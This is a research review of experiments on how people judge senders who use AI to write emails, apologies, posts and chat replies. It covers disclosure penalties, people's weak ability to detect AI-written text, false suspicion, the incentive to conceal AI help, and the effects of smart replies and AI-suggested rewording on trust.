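Work messages are a useful contrast to personal ones because readers have less reason to expect effort or affection in them. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) reports an experiment in which 642 people read either a work email or a social media post in favour of remote working, by someone called JT. They were then told that JT had written it without AI, that JT had used an AI tool "to assist them to refine and present their thoughts", or that an AI tool had written it without JT's help or oversight. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the main analysis used the 547 who correctly recalled who wrote the text.

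| Author, according to the researchers | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

JT scored only 0.15 points lower when AI helped with the work email, and the difference was not statistically significant. When AI helped with the social media post, JT scored 0.79 points lower, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Full AI authorship lowered the score by around 1.4 points in both cases, which is more than a standard deviation.

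The last figure needs careful interpretation. If JT neither helped write the email nor checked it, readers have no evidence that JT agrees with it, so distrust is sensible. Few people who use ChatGPT for email use it that way. Readers in the middle condition, however, were assured that the thoughts were JT's. Some of the difference between the two conditions may therefore reflect whether JT endorsed the message more than how much of it AI wrote.

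Sahebi and colleagues also asked participants how important it is to disclose AI help with writing, and the average answer was 5.40 out of 7. When asked how a disclosure would affect their own view of a text, participants averaged 4.17, slightly above neutral, although the researchers had predicted a negative answer. In the experiment, however, knowing about AI lowered ratings. The researchers call this mismatch the disclosure paradox and worry that it gives people a reason not to disclose. The experiment could not test whether staying silent leads to better ratings, because all participants learned who had written the text.

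Managers face a steeper penalty for using AI when they write praise. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 1,158 full-time U.S. professionals by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman. Each participant read one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on meeting its goals. The sender was either the participant or their supervisor. AI help ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt, and participants sometimes saw the prompt.

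When AI only lightly edited the email, 93% of participants agreed that the supervisor was its author. Only 25% agreed when AI assistance was heavy and no prompt was visible. Over 80% considered the supervisor sincere in the low-assistance conditions, compared with about 40% in the high-assistance ones. But participants found the heavily assisted emails no less effective, and sometimes slightly more so, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI to write such emails. They evidently judged the email's effectiveness, the acceptability of AI use and the supervisor's sincerity separately. In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman says the risk to managers arises at medium to high levels of AI help.

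Participants in Cardon and Coman's study were more lenient about AI use when they imagined doing it themselves. A manager can therefore easily misjudge how a team will react to an AI-assisted email, because the team has to guess at intentions the manager already knows.

Readers sometimes rate text labeled as partly AI-written about as low as text labeled as entirely AI-written. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared three labels in its first study: human, AI, and human + AI. In the main comparison, which used 1,050 ratings, readers found advice labeled "human" more empathic than advice labeled "AI" by 0.27 standard deviations, and more empathic than advice labeled "human + AI" by 0.26. Reliability ratings followed the same pattern. When a label doesn't explain who did what, readers may assume that AI did most of the writing. This could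 also be why a friend's apology was rated a full point lower with the vague label that Khadpe and colleagues used. If so, Ruth would do better to tell Daniel that she had written the apology and used AI to shorten it than to add a standard notice.

### Penalties at work that aren't about messages

Readers might dislike AI use in general, not just in messages. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with 4,439 participants, that tested for a general penalty for using AI at work. In the first, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and were less willing to disclose what they had used.

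Another experiment showed that their fears were justified. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who received help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and as less competent, diligent and independent than either of the other groups. The comparison with a colleague's help shows that the penalty is not simply for needing assistance.

Reif and colleagues then had 1,718 people act as hiring managers, whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate did. Managers who never used AI tended to pick candidates who didn't use it either, while those who used it often tended to pick daily users. In the last experiment, non-users again thought AI users were lazy, which made the candidates seem a poorer fit, especially for manual tasks such as taking notes by hand. For digital tasks, such as sending personalized emails, AI users seemed slightly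 more suitable. That is nearly the opposite of the result for love letters, perhaps because employers see these emails as work to be delivered and don't mind how it is done.

Other research suggests that the penalty extends to other parts of working life. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers assessed identical computer code. Those who believed that an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people were less inclined to help colleagues who worked with AI.

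Findings differ on whether the penalty for using AI depends on who uses it. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older workers, but Reif and colleagues found no such differences when they varied age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and the results were largely the same whatever the doctor's demographics.

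### Emotional support, where the text and the label pull apart

Most of the experiments so far hold the text constant, which leaves out any benefit from better writing. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both the replies people received and what they believed about the source. AI-generated replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they realized that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, summarizing what appears to be the same work, reports that AI and human replies did equally well when they were accurately labeled.

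Later work has replicated the label effect. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which everyone received AI-generated replies with randomly assigned labels. People rated the replies labelled as human more empathic. In *Me vs. the machine?*, readers judged ChatGPT's advice less authentic, less effective and of lower quality when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it.

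In these experiments, the AI appeared to have written the reply itself, so the results are more about how recipients see a chatbot than how they see a friend. But one result from the Rubin study also applies to friends who use AI. When replies were labelled as human, the more people believed that AI had edited a reply, the less empathic they found it. As with the Airbnb guesses, though, people may have suspected AI because the reply disappointed them.

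Using AI to comfort a friend could therefore improve the message but make the friend react less well to it if they know AI was used. Which effect is larger depends on the writer, since someone who already writes well gains little from the chatbot but still gets the worse reaction.

### Filters and avatars in video calls

AI can also change how a sender looks. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 Americans six short video clips of people describing someone they knew. Half of the stories were lies. Participants saw the original recording in a Microsoft Teams window, a version with smoothed skin, adjusted lighting and a virtual background, or an animated avatar designed to resemble the speaker. In one experiment each participant saw only one kind of video, and in the other they saw two of each. After every clip, they judged whether the speaker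 was lying and rated their confidence in that judgment and how trustworthy the speaker seemed. Participants who judged at least five of the six clips correctly received a bonus equal to their pay.

| Measure and setting | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1), one kind of video | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.485 |
| Trust (0 to 1), mixed | 0.499 | 0.477 | 0.419 |
| Confidence (0 to 1), one kind of video | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
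| Confidence (0 to 1), mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Correct lie or truth judgements, one kind of video | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Correct lie or truth judgements, mixed | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |

Avatars lowered trust by about 0.3 standard deviations in the mixed setting and only about 0.1 in the other. Retouching lowered trust slightly, and only in the mixed setting. This is the same pattern as the Replicant Effect, which was found seven years earlier in another medium. Confidence fell only in the mixed setting, and more for avatars than for retouching.

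Avatars didn't change how accurately participants detected lies. Participants did little better than chance with every kind of video, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The study could have detected a change of 3 to 5 percentage points but not one of 1 or 2. Participants were also no more likely to accuse people with avatars of lying. They believed between 58% and 62% of stories in every condition, even though they judged speakers with avatars less trustworthy.

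The avatars changed which cues people thought they were using. With original videos, 42% cited gaze and eye contact as a main influence on their last judgement, compared with 17% with avatars. With avatars, more people cited fluent speech, tone of voice and the details of the story. Navajas Fernández and colleagues suggest that people felt less sure with avatars because they had lost familiar cues, even though these cues had not been helping them detect lies.

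An avatar removes information as well as revealing AI use, unlike a label on a text, so the drop in trust may not come only from knowing that AI was used. The result for avatars in the uniform setting is also fragile. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.032), and the researchers doubled the planned sample of 1,000 participants after examining the first responses, which can inflate the chance of a false positive. The effect in the mixed setting was far too strong for this to matter.

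### Familiarity, reasons and closeness

People who know AI well tend to penalize its users less. Nakano and colleagues found more tolerance, and sometimes appreciation, among readers with higher AI literacy, which they measured by asking how well people could use AI, detect it and resist its influence. In Dolan's account of the Reif experiments, frequent users were less likely to see other users as lazy. The study of family doctors found stronger effects among younger participants, so the penalty may not fade as younger generations replace older ones. Neither age nor familiarity was randomly assigned, so people who begin using AI won't necessarily become more forgiving.

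Researchers have rarely studied the sender's reason for using AI. Claessens and colleagues show that a good reason doesn't remove the penalty for using AI in personal messages, but the experiments described here give no separate results for senders who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. It is reasonable to expect recipients to be more lenient towards these senders. If Daniel knows that Ruth finds writing painful, her use of AI is weak evidence of how much she cares. But Khadpe and colleagues' participants mostly imagined a sympathetic reason on their own and still rated the sender lower. Some people would also have to reveal a disability to be forgiven for using a tool that helps with it.

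The effect of closeness is harder to judge because researchers have mostly varied the kind of message, not the relationship. Condolences and love letters go to people the sender is close to, so a larger penalty for using AI in them could come from the relationship or from the kind of message. Under the costly-signal account, a close friend's existing trust should reduce the penalty, but a close friend may also feel entitled to more effort. Jessica Reif told Dolan that the workplace effects might be weaker when evaluators already know the person, since her participants were giving first impressions of someone they had only read about.

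### What labelled vignettes leave out

Participants in a vignette study see a message, a label and little else. Daniel would also hear Ruth's voice on the phone the next day, know how well she has kept past promises, and see what she does about the fish. Without such information, participants may rely on the label more than a real recipient would. But they also have no relationship at stake, which may make them react less strongly, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

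Labels in experiments are also unusually hard to miss. Liu and colleagues kept a reminder at the top of every email and excluded people who could not recall it at the end. Sahebi and colleagues excluded participants who misidentified the author, which removed 4% from the human condition but 18% and 22% from the conditions with AI. Their results held when they included everyone, so the exclusions did not create the penalty. But around a fifth of people in the AI conditions missed or misunderstood a statement about authorship that they had just been shown, and people would presumably miss a small notice under a text message more often.

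The comparison group can also exaggerate the penalty. In several studies, readers in this group were explicitly assured that a person wrote the message. JT's readers learned that no AI was involved, and one of them said this impressed them most. Ordinary messages come with no such assurance, although *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that recipients who see no label tend to assume a person wrote the message anyway.

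Most of these studies also collect only ratings. In the hiring experiment, however, managers' choices affected their pay, and in experiments with trust games, the two people played for money with each other. But a hiring manager may avoid an AI user for reasons unrelated to liking or trust.

Finally, each participant typically reacts only once, within minutes. Daniel might take offense at the first AI-written apology but not mind by the tenth, or he might excuse the first and come to resent the habit. Some of Cardon and Coman's respondents worried that a workplace would come to feel impersonal if managers wrote this way all the time. These experiments also don't let the recipient reply. Outside an experiment, Daniel could ask Ruth why she used a chatbot, and her answer might matter more than the label.

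## Experiments in which recipients are not told

Daniel can only ask Ruth why she used a chatbot if he suspects that she did. Most real messages have no label disclosing AI use, so his opinion of her depends on whether he thinks of AI when he reads her apology, and on how well he can then judge who wrote it.

### What people assume about an unlabelled message

Zhu and Molnar ran two experiments to find out whether people suspect AI use when nobody mentions it. For the first, in November 2024, they asked 647 American online workers to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to be their nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long, and the researchers lightly edited them. Neither the recruitment notice nor the instructions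 mentioned AI.

After participants read the email, the researchers told one group that Alex had written it alone and another that a chatbot had generated all of it and Alex had changed nothing. They told a third group that either could be true. The last group, like most people who get an email, was told nothing about how it was written. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a score on which 0 is the average for that email.

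| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who were not told who wrote the email rated Alex about as highly as those who knew that Alex had written it. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations and not statistically significant, compared with 1.69 between participants who knew that Alex had written the email and those who knew that an AI had. Given the margin of error, if general suspicion lowered ratings when authorship was undisclosed, it did so by no more than about 6% of that larger difference.

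Mentioning the possibility of AI lowered Alex's score by 0.51 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. This suggests that participants hadn't thought of AI on their own. If they had already considered it and given Alex the benefit of the doubt, a reminder should have made little difference. However, participants could also infer from a reminder what the researchers are interested in, which could exaggerate the effect.

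Zhu and Molnar's formula, which treats an impression under uncertainty as a weighted average, can be turned around to estimate how likely the uncertain group thought AI authorship was:

$$p_{AI} = \frac{I_H - I_U}{I_H - I_{AI}} = \frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.39 + 0.94} \approx 0.19$$

They consider this 19% too low, because 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. The comparison is weak because the 46% is the share of people who did this at least once, not the share of messages, and it includes editing, whereas the uncertain group was asked about an entirely generated email. Online workers may also use AI more than most people do. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, only 20% of US adults had ever used AI to write an email. So 19% could be a fair guess, or even a high one. The result for the group that knew nothing doesn't depend on whether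 19% is too low, since any sensible estimate is above zero.

Participants were more trusting of people they knew. On average they guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may want to think well of those close to them, and that wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being naive.

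The second experiment, seven months later, tested whether people had become more suspicious as they grew used to chatbots. As Dolan describes it, 654 new participants read messages that included a social media post about an internship, a dating profile and, as in Ruth's case, texts apologizing for a cancelled dinner. This time they also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's true feelings. Knowing that the sender had used AI lowered all three ratings. Participants who knew nothing about who wrote the message assumed as much mental effort as those who knew that a person had written it, and the two groups' impressions of the sender again matched.

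Lower ratings for effort and for how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings statistically accounted for the entire penalty. This fits the costly-signal theory but can't prove it, because people who already think badly of a sender may rate that sender lower on everything.

Frequent users of generative AI were no more suspicious than anyone else, which surprised the researchers. In *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, Molnar defines frequent use as at least every other day. These users penalized known AI use slightly less than others did, but they also assumed that a person had written any message without a label. Ruth could therefore use a chatbot for her own apologies and never wonder whether Daniel had used one for his.

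In both experiments the sender was fictional, so even participants who imagined a close friend had no earlier messages to compare with the new one. Daniel has years of Ruth's texts, and he might wonder whether she was using AI if she usually wrote "soz" and suddenly began sending balanced paragraphs. Molnar told Dolan that the next step is to find out what triggers suspicion, such as high stakes or a bad experience. Molnar thinks university teachers are already so vigilant that some see AI in writing that is entirely human.

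### How people try to spot AI text

A recipient who thinks of AI still has to decide whether it wrote a particular message. The standard evidence on whether people can tell is *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023). In six experiments, it asked 4,600 people to distinguish human from AI-generated self-descriptions written for professional, hospitality and dating sites. They were right 50–52% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), while guessing would give about 50%.

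Copper Sun's *What the research says about trust in AI content* (2026), a marketing company's summary of the study, lists some of the cues that participants took as signs of a human writer: first-person pronouns, mentions of family and relationships, and colloquial language. These cues were at least as common in the AI text, which isn't very surprising because language models learn from text by people who write about their families in the first person. Senders can also exploit such cues by asking a chatbot for a casual message that mentions their children.

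Later results are similar for other kinds of writing. In the studies Dibia reviews, training raised accuracy only to about 55%, and readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%, while rating the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that readers also failed to identify AI-written fiction.

Dibia cites an exception, a study in which people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away. This result is compatible with Zhu and Molnar's finding about heavy users because the two studies measured different things. The people in the non-fiction study were looking for AI, while the heavy users who read Alex's email had no reason to look. A frequent user may be able to recognize AI writing and still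 not notice it in a message from a friend. Length probably matters too, because a two-line text gives even an expert little evidence.

Typos may now suggest that a person took the trouble to write a message. *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) reports on changing norms of writing and describes "Did AI write that?" as a new online insult. Earlier research by Nicole Ellison, a professor at the University of Michigan, found that people held typos against a writer, especially in online dating. If typos are now a sign of effort, they will be a useful one only until senders start asking chatbots to include them.

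More reliable clues come from outside the prose. Dibia analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026, and found that 4.4% accused a book of being AI-generated. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or a chatbot's replies pasted into the text. The equivalent in a personal message would be a leftover chatbot line offering to make the apology warmer. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. Reviewers who raised AI complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did, by 0.90 standard deviations. A bad impression of a text can evidently lead readers to suspect AI, and the suspicion can also worsen their impression.

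### Who gets wrongly suspected

If readers can't tell AI text from human text and most messages are human-written, most of the people they suspect of using AI will have written their messages themselves. Suppose AI wrote 10 of every 100 messages and a reader suspects 20 of the 100 at random. On average, 18 of those 20 will be human-written. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) argues that distrust of text that sounds like AI probably falls on the wrong content as often as the right content. In this example, it would fall on the wrong content nine times as often as the right content.

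The best data on false suspicion come from a crisis helpline in India. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, used a language model to search 75,777 WhatsApp conversations for clients who suspected they were talking to AI. Trained human counselors conducted all the conversations, and the helpline prohibited unsanctioned use of AI, but clients voiced suspicion in 1,157 conversations (1.5%). The clients who voiced suspicion were more often male than clients overall (39% against 29%) and more often aged 18 to 24 (61% against 53%).

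Most of these clients became suspicious in the first half of the conversation, often after the counselor had failed to answer a question directly, repeated a phrase, sounded impersonal or replied slowly. Shah and colleagues note that heavy message volumes, several chats at once or standard safety scripts may partly explain these patterns. People who write under pressure or to a formula may therefore be the most likely to be wrongly suspected, and they could include someone texting condolences from work.

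Some of the suspicion may have been justified. Many conversations began with automated messages, which clients could have mistaken for the counselor's even though they were clearly marked. A few counselors may also have broken the rule. The data also don't include doubts that clients kept to themselves.

Denial usually worked. When counselors reassured clients, as they did in 84% of cases, 55% of those clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counselors steered the conversation back to the client's problem instead, 52% of clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. Counselors chose how to respond, so the clients in the two groups may have differed from the start. A sender who did use AI could presumably reassure people just as well, because a false denial looks the same as a truthful one in a chat window.

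Kadoma and colleagues introduced the term "perceptual harm" for the harm people suffer when others suspect them of using AI, whether or not they did. In their experiments, participants evaluated profiles of fictional freelance writers. Participants who suspected a writer of using AI thought less of the writing and were less willing to hire the writer. This held across demographic groups. The evidence that participants suspect some groups more than others was mixed.

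Tone may matter too. Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports a University of Michigan study in which people questioned the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. If they treat human-written messages the same way, false suspicion will fall mainly on people who send thanks, praise and apologies.

### Why it pays to say nothing

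These results give Ruth a reason not to tell Daniel that she used a chatbot, since he will probably think less of her if she does and will probably assume that she wrote the apology herself if she doesn't. Molnar calls this a moral dilemma because people who use AI in secret get its benefits at almost no risk, while those who admit it damage their reputations. He told Dolan that secret use also puts people who can't or won't use AI at a disadvantage, since they look less articulate than the secret users.

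The strength of the incentive to conceal AI help depends on the chance of being found out and the consequences. Suppose Daniel's opinion of Ruth would fall by 10 points if she disclosed the help and would not change if she concealed it successfully. If he found out by himself, he might also mind the concealment, so his opinion could fall by more than 10 points. Her expected loss from concealment is the chance of discovery multiplied by the size of that fall.

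| Cost if Daniel finds out | 5% chance of discovery | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 points | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 50 points | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |

Concealment is the better choice, in this narrow sense, wherever the figure is below 10. In general it pays as long as

$$q < \frac{D}{C}$$

where $q$ is the chance of discovery, $D$ is the cost of disclosure and $C$ is the cost of discovery. If discovery is twice as costly as disclosure, Ruth gains by concealing unless Daniel has at least an even chance of finding out. If it is five times as costly, a 20% chance is enough to remove the advantage.

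The numbers are invented, but the formula shows weak points in the argument. One is that Zhu and Molnar measured reactions to a single message, while Ruth will write to Daniel for years. If each message has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that he catches her at least once in 20 messages is 64%. Concealment is therefore safer in a job application than in a marriage, where there is also more to lose.

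The case for staying silent is weaker when AI gave less help. Zhu and Molnar tested only messages that AI had written in full. If Ruth used AI only to fix her grammar, she might lose 2 points instead of 10 by disclosing it. If she still lost 20 when Daniel found out, because he imagined something worse, she would do better to tell him as soon as the chance of discovery passed 10%.

Ruth could also write the apology herself. She would lose no points, but it would take more effort and might be less polished. In the table's middle row, where the chance of discovery is 50%, she loses 10 points whether she conceals or discloses her use of AI, so she would do better to write the apology herself unless avoiding the effort is worth more than 10 points to her. Better detection might therefore lead people to stop using AI for personal messages before it leads them to disclose that they use it.

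General suspicion is much less effective than detection at encouraging honesty. If Daniel suspects honest and AI-written apologies equally often, Ruth can't protect herself by writing her own. Suspicion doesn't make disclosure attractive either. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, messages whose senders admitted using AI scored 1.37 points lower on the study's scale than unlabelled messages, and still 1.07 points lower when participants knew that AI was a possibility. By their formula, an unlabelled message scores as badly as a disclosed one only when recipients are certain that AI wrote it. Honest writers could try to escape suspicion by adding "I wrote this myself", but people who used AI could add the same line.

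Disclosure would be the better choice if recipients rewarded it, and some do. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew a language model had been involved. Many considered disclosure a professional duty, so they may have seen it as a sign of integrity. The study also suggests that such readers look for traces of AI anyway, and that disclosure lets them focus on the content instead. Friends who read an apology have different expectations, and in the experiments on personal messages, disclosure did not remove the penalty.

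### Whether suspicion is growing

In the helpline data, the share of conversations in which clients suspected AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Busier counselors or more scripted replies could explain part of the rise, but growing familiarity with chatbots is a plausible cause.

Zhu and Molnar found no sign of default suspicion in either experiment, although the second took place a few months after the helpline data end. Their finding is compatible with the helpline data. If 2.6% of participants had been certain that a chatbot wrote Alex's email and the rest had no doubts, the average impression would have fallen by only about 0.03 points, too little for an experiment of that size to detect. Helpline clients also have more reason for suspicion than someone reading one polished email, because they are talking live to a stranger who may answer slowly.

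Evidence from 2026 shows that some people now look for signs of AI, but not how fast their number is growing. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments in two Reddit communities whose members try to work out whether images, videos and text are AI-generated. People who join such a community are more suspicious than most. Dibia collected reviews only once, so they can't show a trend. The rate of accusations was 35% for books about generative AI and less than 6% in every other category. Readers may think of AI more easily when a book is about it, or those books may contain more AI text.

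The helpline figures and Zhu and Molnar's experiments end by mid-2025, and neither tracked messages between people who know each other. Suspicion has grown in at least one setting where strangers talk by text, but there is no comparable evidence that friends and partners have begun to doubt each other's messages.

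## Live conversations and games played for money

A conversation gives people more information to judge each other by than a single message does. If Ruth and Daniel text back and forth about dinner, each message affects the next, and AI help can change how well they get on even if Daniel never thinks about AI. Researchers have studied this by giving people writing assistants in live chats and in games where trusting the wrong person costs money. In most of these studies AI help did little harm to trust, and in some it made people like each other more, whereas experiments with imagined senders usually find that people judge a sender more harshly for using AI. But almost all the participants were strangers who met once, for a few minutes.

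### Smart replies between strangers

Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment, which showed how badly people guess their partner's use of smart replies, mainly tested how smart replies affect cooperation and liking. The researchers recruited 219 pairs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each pair to agree on the three best ways for the site to handle unfairly rejected work. They randomly assigned Google's smart replies to each person separately, so both, one or neither member of a pair could have them. The chats averaged about seven minutes and 21 messages. Afterwards people rated how cooperative the conversation had been and how well adjectives such as "kindhearted" described their partner. The researchers used the adjective ratings to calculate an affiliation score, which is roughly how friendly the partner seemed.

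The obvious comparison, between people who used many smart replies and people who used few, would be misleading. An agreeable person may tap "Sounds great!" more often, and would have been well liked anyway. The researchers couldn't make anyone use smart replies, but they did control who had them. They therefore used instrumental variables, a method from economics that relies only on the differences in use that random assignment created. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

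$$b = \frac{R_1 - R_0}{U_1 - U_0}$$

Here $R_1$ is the average rating people with smart replies received from their partners, and $R_0$ is the average for people without them. $U_1$ and $U_0$ are the shares of each group's messages that were smart replies, so $U_0$ is zero. Suppose having smart replies raised someone's rating by 2 points, and people who had them used them for 20% of their messages. Then $b$ is 2/0.2, or 10 points for going from no smart replies to only smart replies.

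The method works only if access to smart replies affects the partner's ratings only when people use them. That is plausible, because nobody knew whether their partner had smart replies. The assumption would fail if seeing cheerful suggestions made people type more cheerfully themselves. Hohenstein and colleagues found no significant change of that kind, although they could have missed a small one.

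Actual use improved both ratings. The published coefficients look very large because they describe a partner going from 0% to 100% smart replies, and nobody in the analysis came close to 100%. The researchers excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked on suggestions. Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, so the effects at that level are more informative. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published test statistics.

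| Rating of the partner | Effect of going from 0% to 100% | Effect at 14.3% | Approximate range at 14.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 15.66 points | 2.2 points | 0.4 to 4 |
| Affiliation | 21.79 points | 3.1 points | 1 to 5 |

Participants answered seven questions about cooperation, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The score is presumably the sum of the seven answers, since a change of 15.66 would not fit on a 7-point scale. If so, 2.2 points is about a third of a point per question. The affiliation score comes from a weighted formula, so its points are harder to interpret. The true benefit could be very small on both measures.

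By contrast, the more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and friendly, and the more dominant, they found that partner, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. But this is only a correlation. The researchers explained what smart replies were after the chat, then asked how often the partner had used them, so someone who had just had a stilted conversation may have blamed smart replies for it. Hohenstein and colleagues conclude that open use would undermine the benefits of smart replies, but the experiment could not test that because nobody in it used them openly.

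### Why smart replies might help

Hohenstein and colleagues favour tone as the explanation, because commercial smart replies tend to be positive. To study tone directly, they ran a second experiment with 291 new pairs. Both people in each pair saw either Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions such as "I like it", only negative ones such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. A program then scored the emotional tone of the messages from −1 to 1.

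Chats with negative smart replies were 0.35 standard deviations more negative than chats with positive ones, and 0.32 more negative than chats with Google's. The differences almost disappeared when the researchers scored only what people had typed. So the smart replies changed the conversation because people sent them, and had little influence on what people typed themselves.

In the first experiment, people did write slightly more positively to partners who used smart replies, even in messages they typed themselves. At the observed level of use, the increase was about 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1, which Daniel would be unlikely to notice.

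Tone may not be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, Google's suggestions did not make chats significantly more positive than having no suggestions, and the researchers did not report how much the partners liked each other. Speed is another possible explanation. In the first experiment, having smart replies available led to 10.2% more messages per minute. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who answered business emails quickly seemed more credible and attractive. The topic may also have helped, since Mechanical Turk workers discussing unfair rejections are mostly on the same side, and a quick "I agree" is often a suitable reply.

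These were one-tap phrases from a system that predates ChatGPT. A current assistant can write Ruth's whole side of the conversation and adapt it to Daniel, which might increase the benefit or make her sound unlike herself.

### Blame when a conversation fails

People can also blame a visible AI assistant instead of each other. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), 113 university students chatted with a stranger, first about anything they liked and then about a lifeboat with five places for nine people. The stranger was an actor who worked for the researchers and followed either an agreeable script or an obstructive one that made agreement impossible. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued messaging app with smart replies. The actor never used Allo's suggestions. The researchers analysed 98 conversations after excluding those in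 which the actor's wording was unusual.

| Average rating | WhatsApp | Allo, with smart replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in partner after agreement | 4.80 | 5.76 |
| Trust in partner after failure | 1.92 | 3.04 |
| Partner's share of responsibility for agreement | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Partner's share of responsibility for failure | 83.5% | 64.0% |

Trust was higher with smart replies, whether or not the pair agreed, although Hohenstein and Jung had predicted it would be lower. After a failure, students also held their partner less responsible and assigned some responsibility to the AI. The term "moral crumple zone" normally describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, but here the AI took some of the blame for a person.

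The shift in blame is less impressive than it looks, because WhatsApp users divided 100% between themselves and their partner, while Allo users could also blame the AI. After failed conversations on Allo, students gave themselves 20% and their partner 64%, which leaves about 16% for the AI. That accounts for most of the 19.5-point fall in the partner's share. People may spread blame over whatever options they are given. The trust result doesn't have this problem, since everyone answered the same questions about their partner. However, it comes from only about 25 students per group, and the two apps differed in more than their smart replies.

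The experiment suggests that knowing AI is present doesn't necessarily make people think worse of each other. The actor's lines came from a list of smart replies that the researchers had used before, so students on Allo had some reason to suspect that AI had written them, but they still trusted the actor more. Daniel might be more forgiving of a curt "OK" from Ruth if he knows that her phone suggests such answers.

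### Suggested rewording in political arguments

For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not for live conversations. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three new versions. One restated the partner's point to show understanding, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was just more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. Only the person with the assistant saw a tutorial about it.

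People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The accepted versions contained more acknowledgement, agreement and positive emotion than the original messages, but the topics stayed the same. In chats with at least one suggestion, the partners of people using the assistant rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected than people in ordinary chats of the same length. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", meaning willingness to respect and understand political opponents in general. In chats with the maximum of four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points.

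Only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted that long. Comparing chats by length is fair only if the assistant did not affect who stayed. Argyle and colleagues tested this assumption and found it reasonable.

The people using the assistant did not find the conversation better, which makes sense because their partners had no help in showing them understanding. Yet their willingness to respect opponents rose about as much as their partners' did. A partner who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may credit the sender with a thought that came from GPT-3. But the sender chose to send that sentence and also seems to have become somewhat more open-minded, which is some reason not to call the help fake. Opinions on gun laws changed no more with the assistant than without it.

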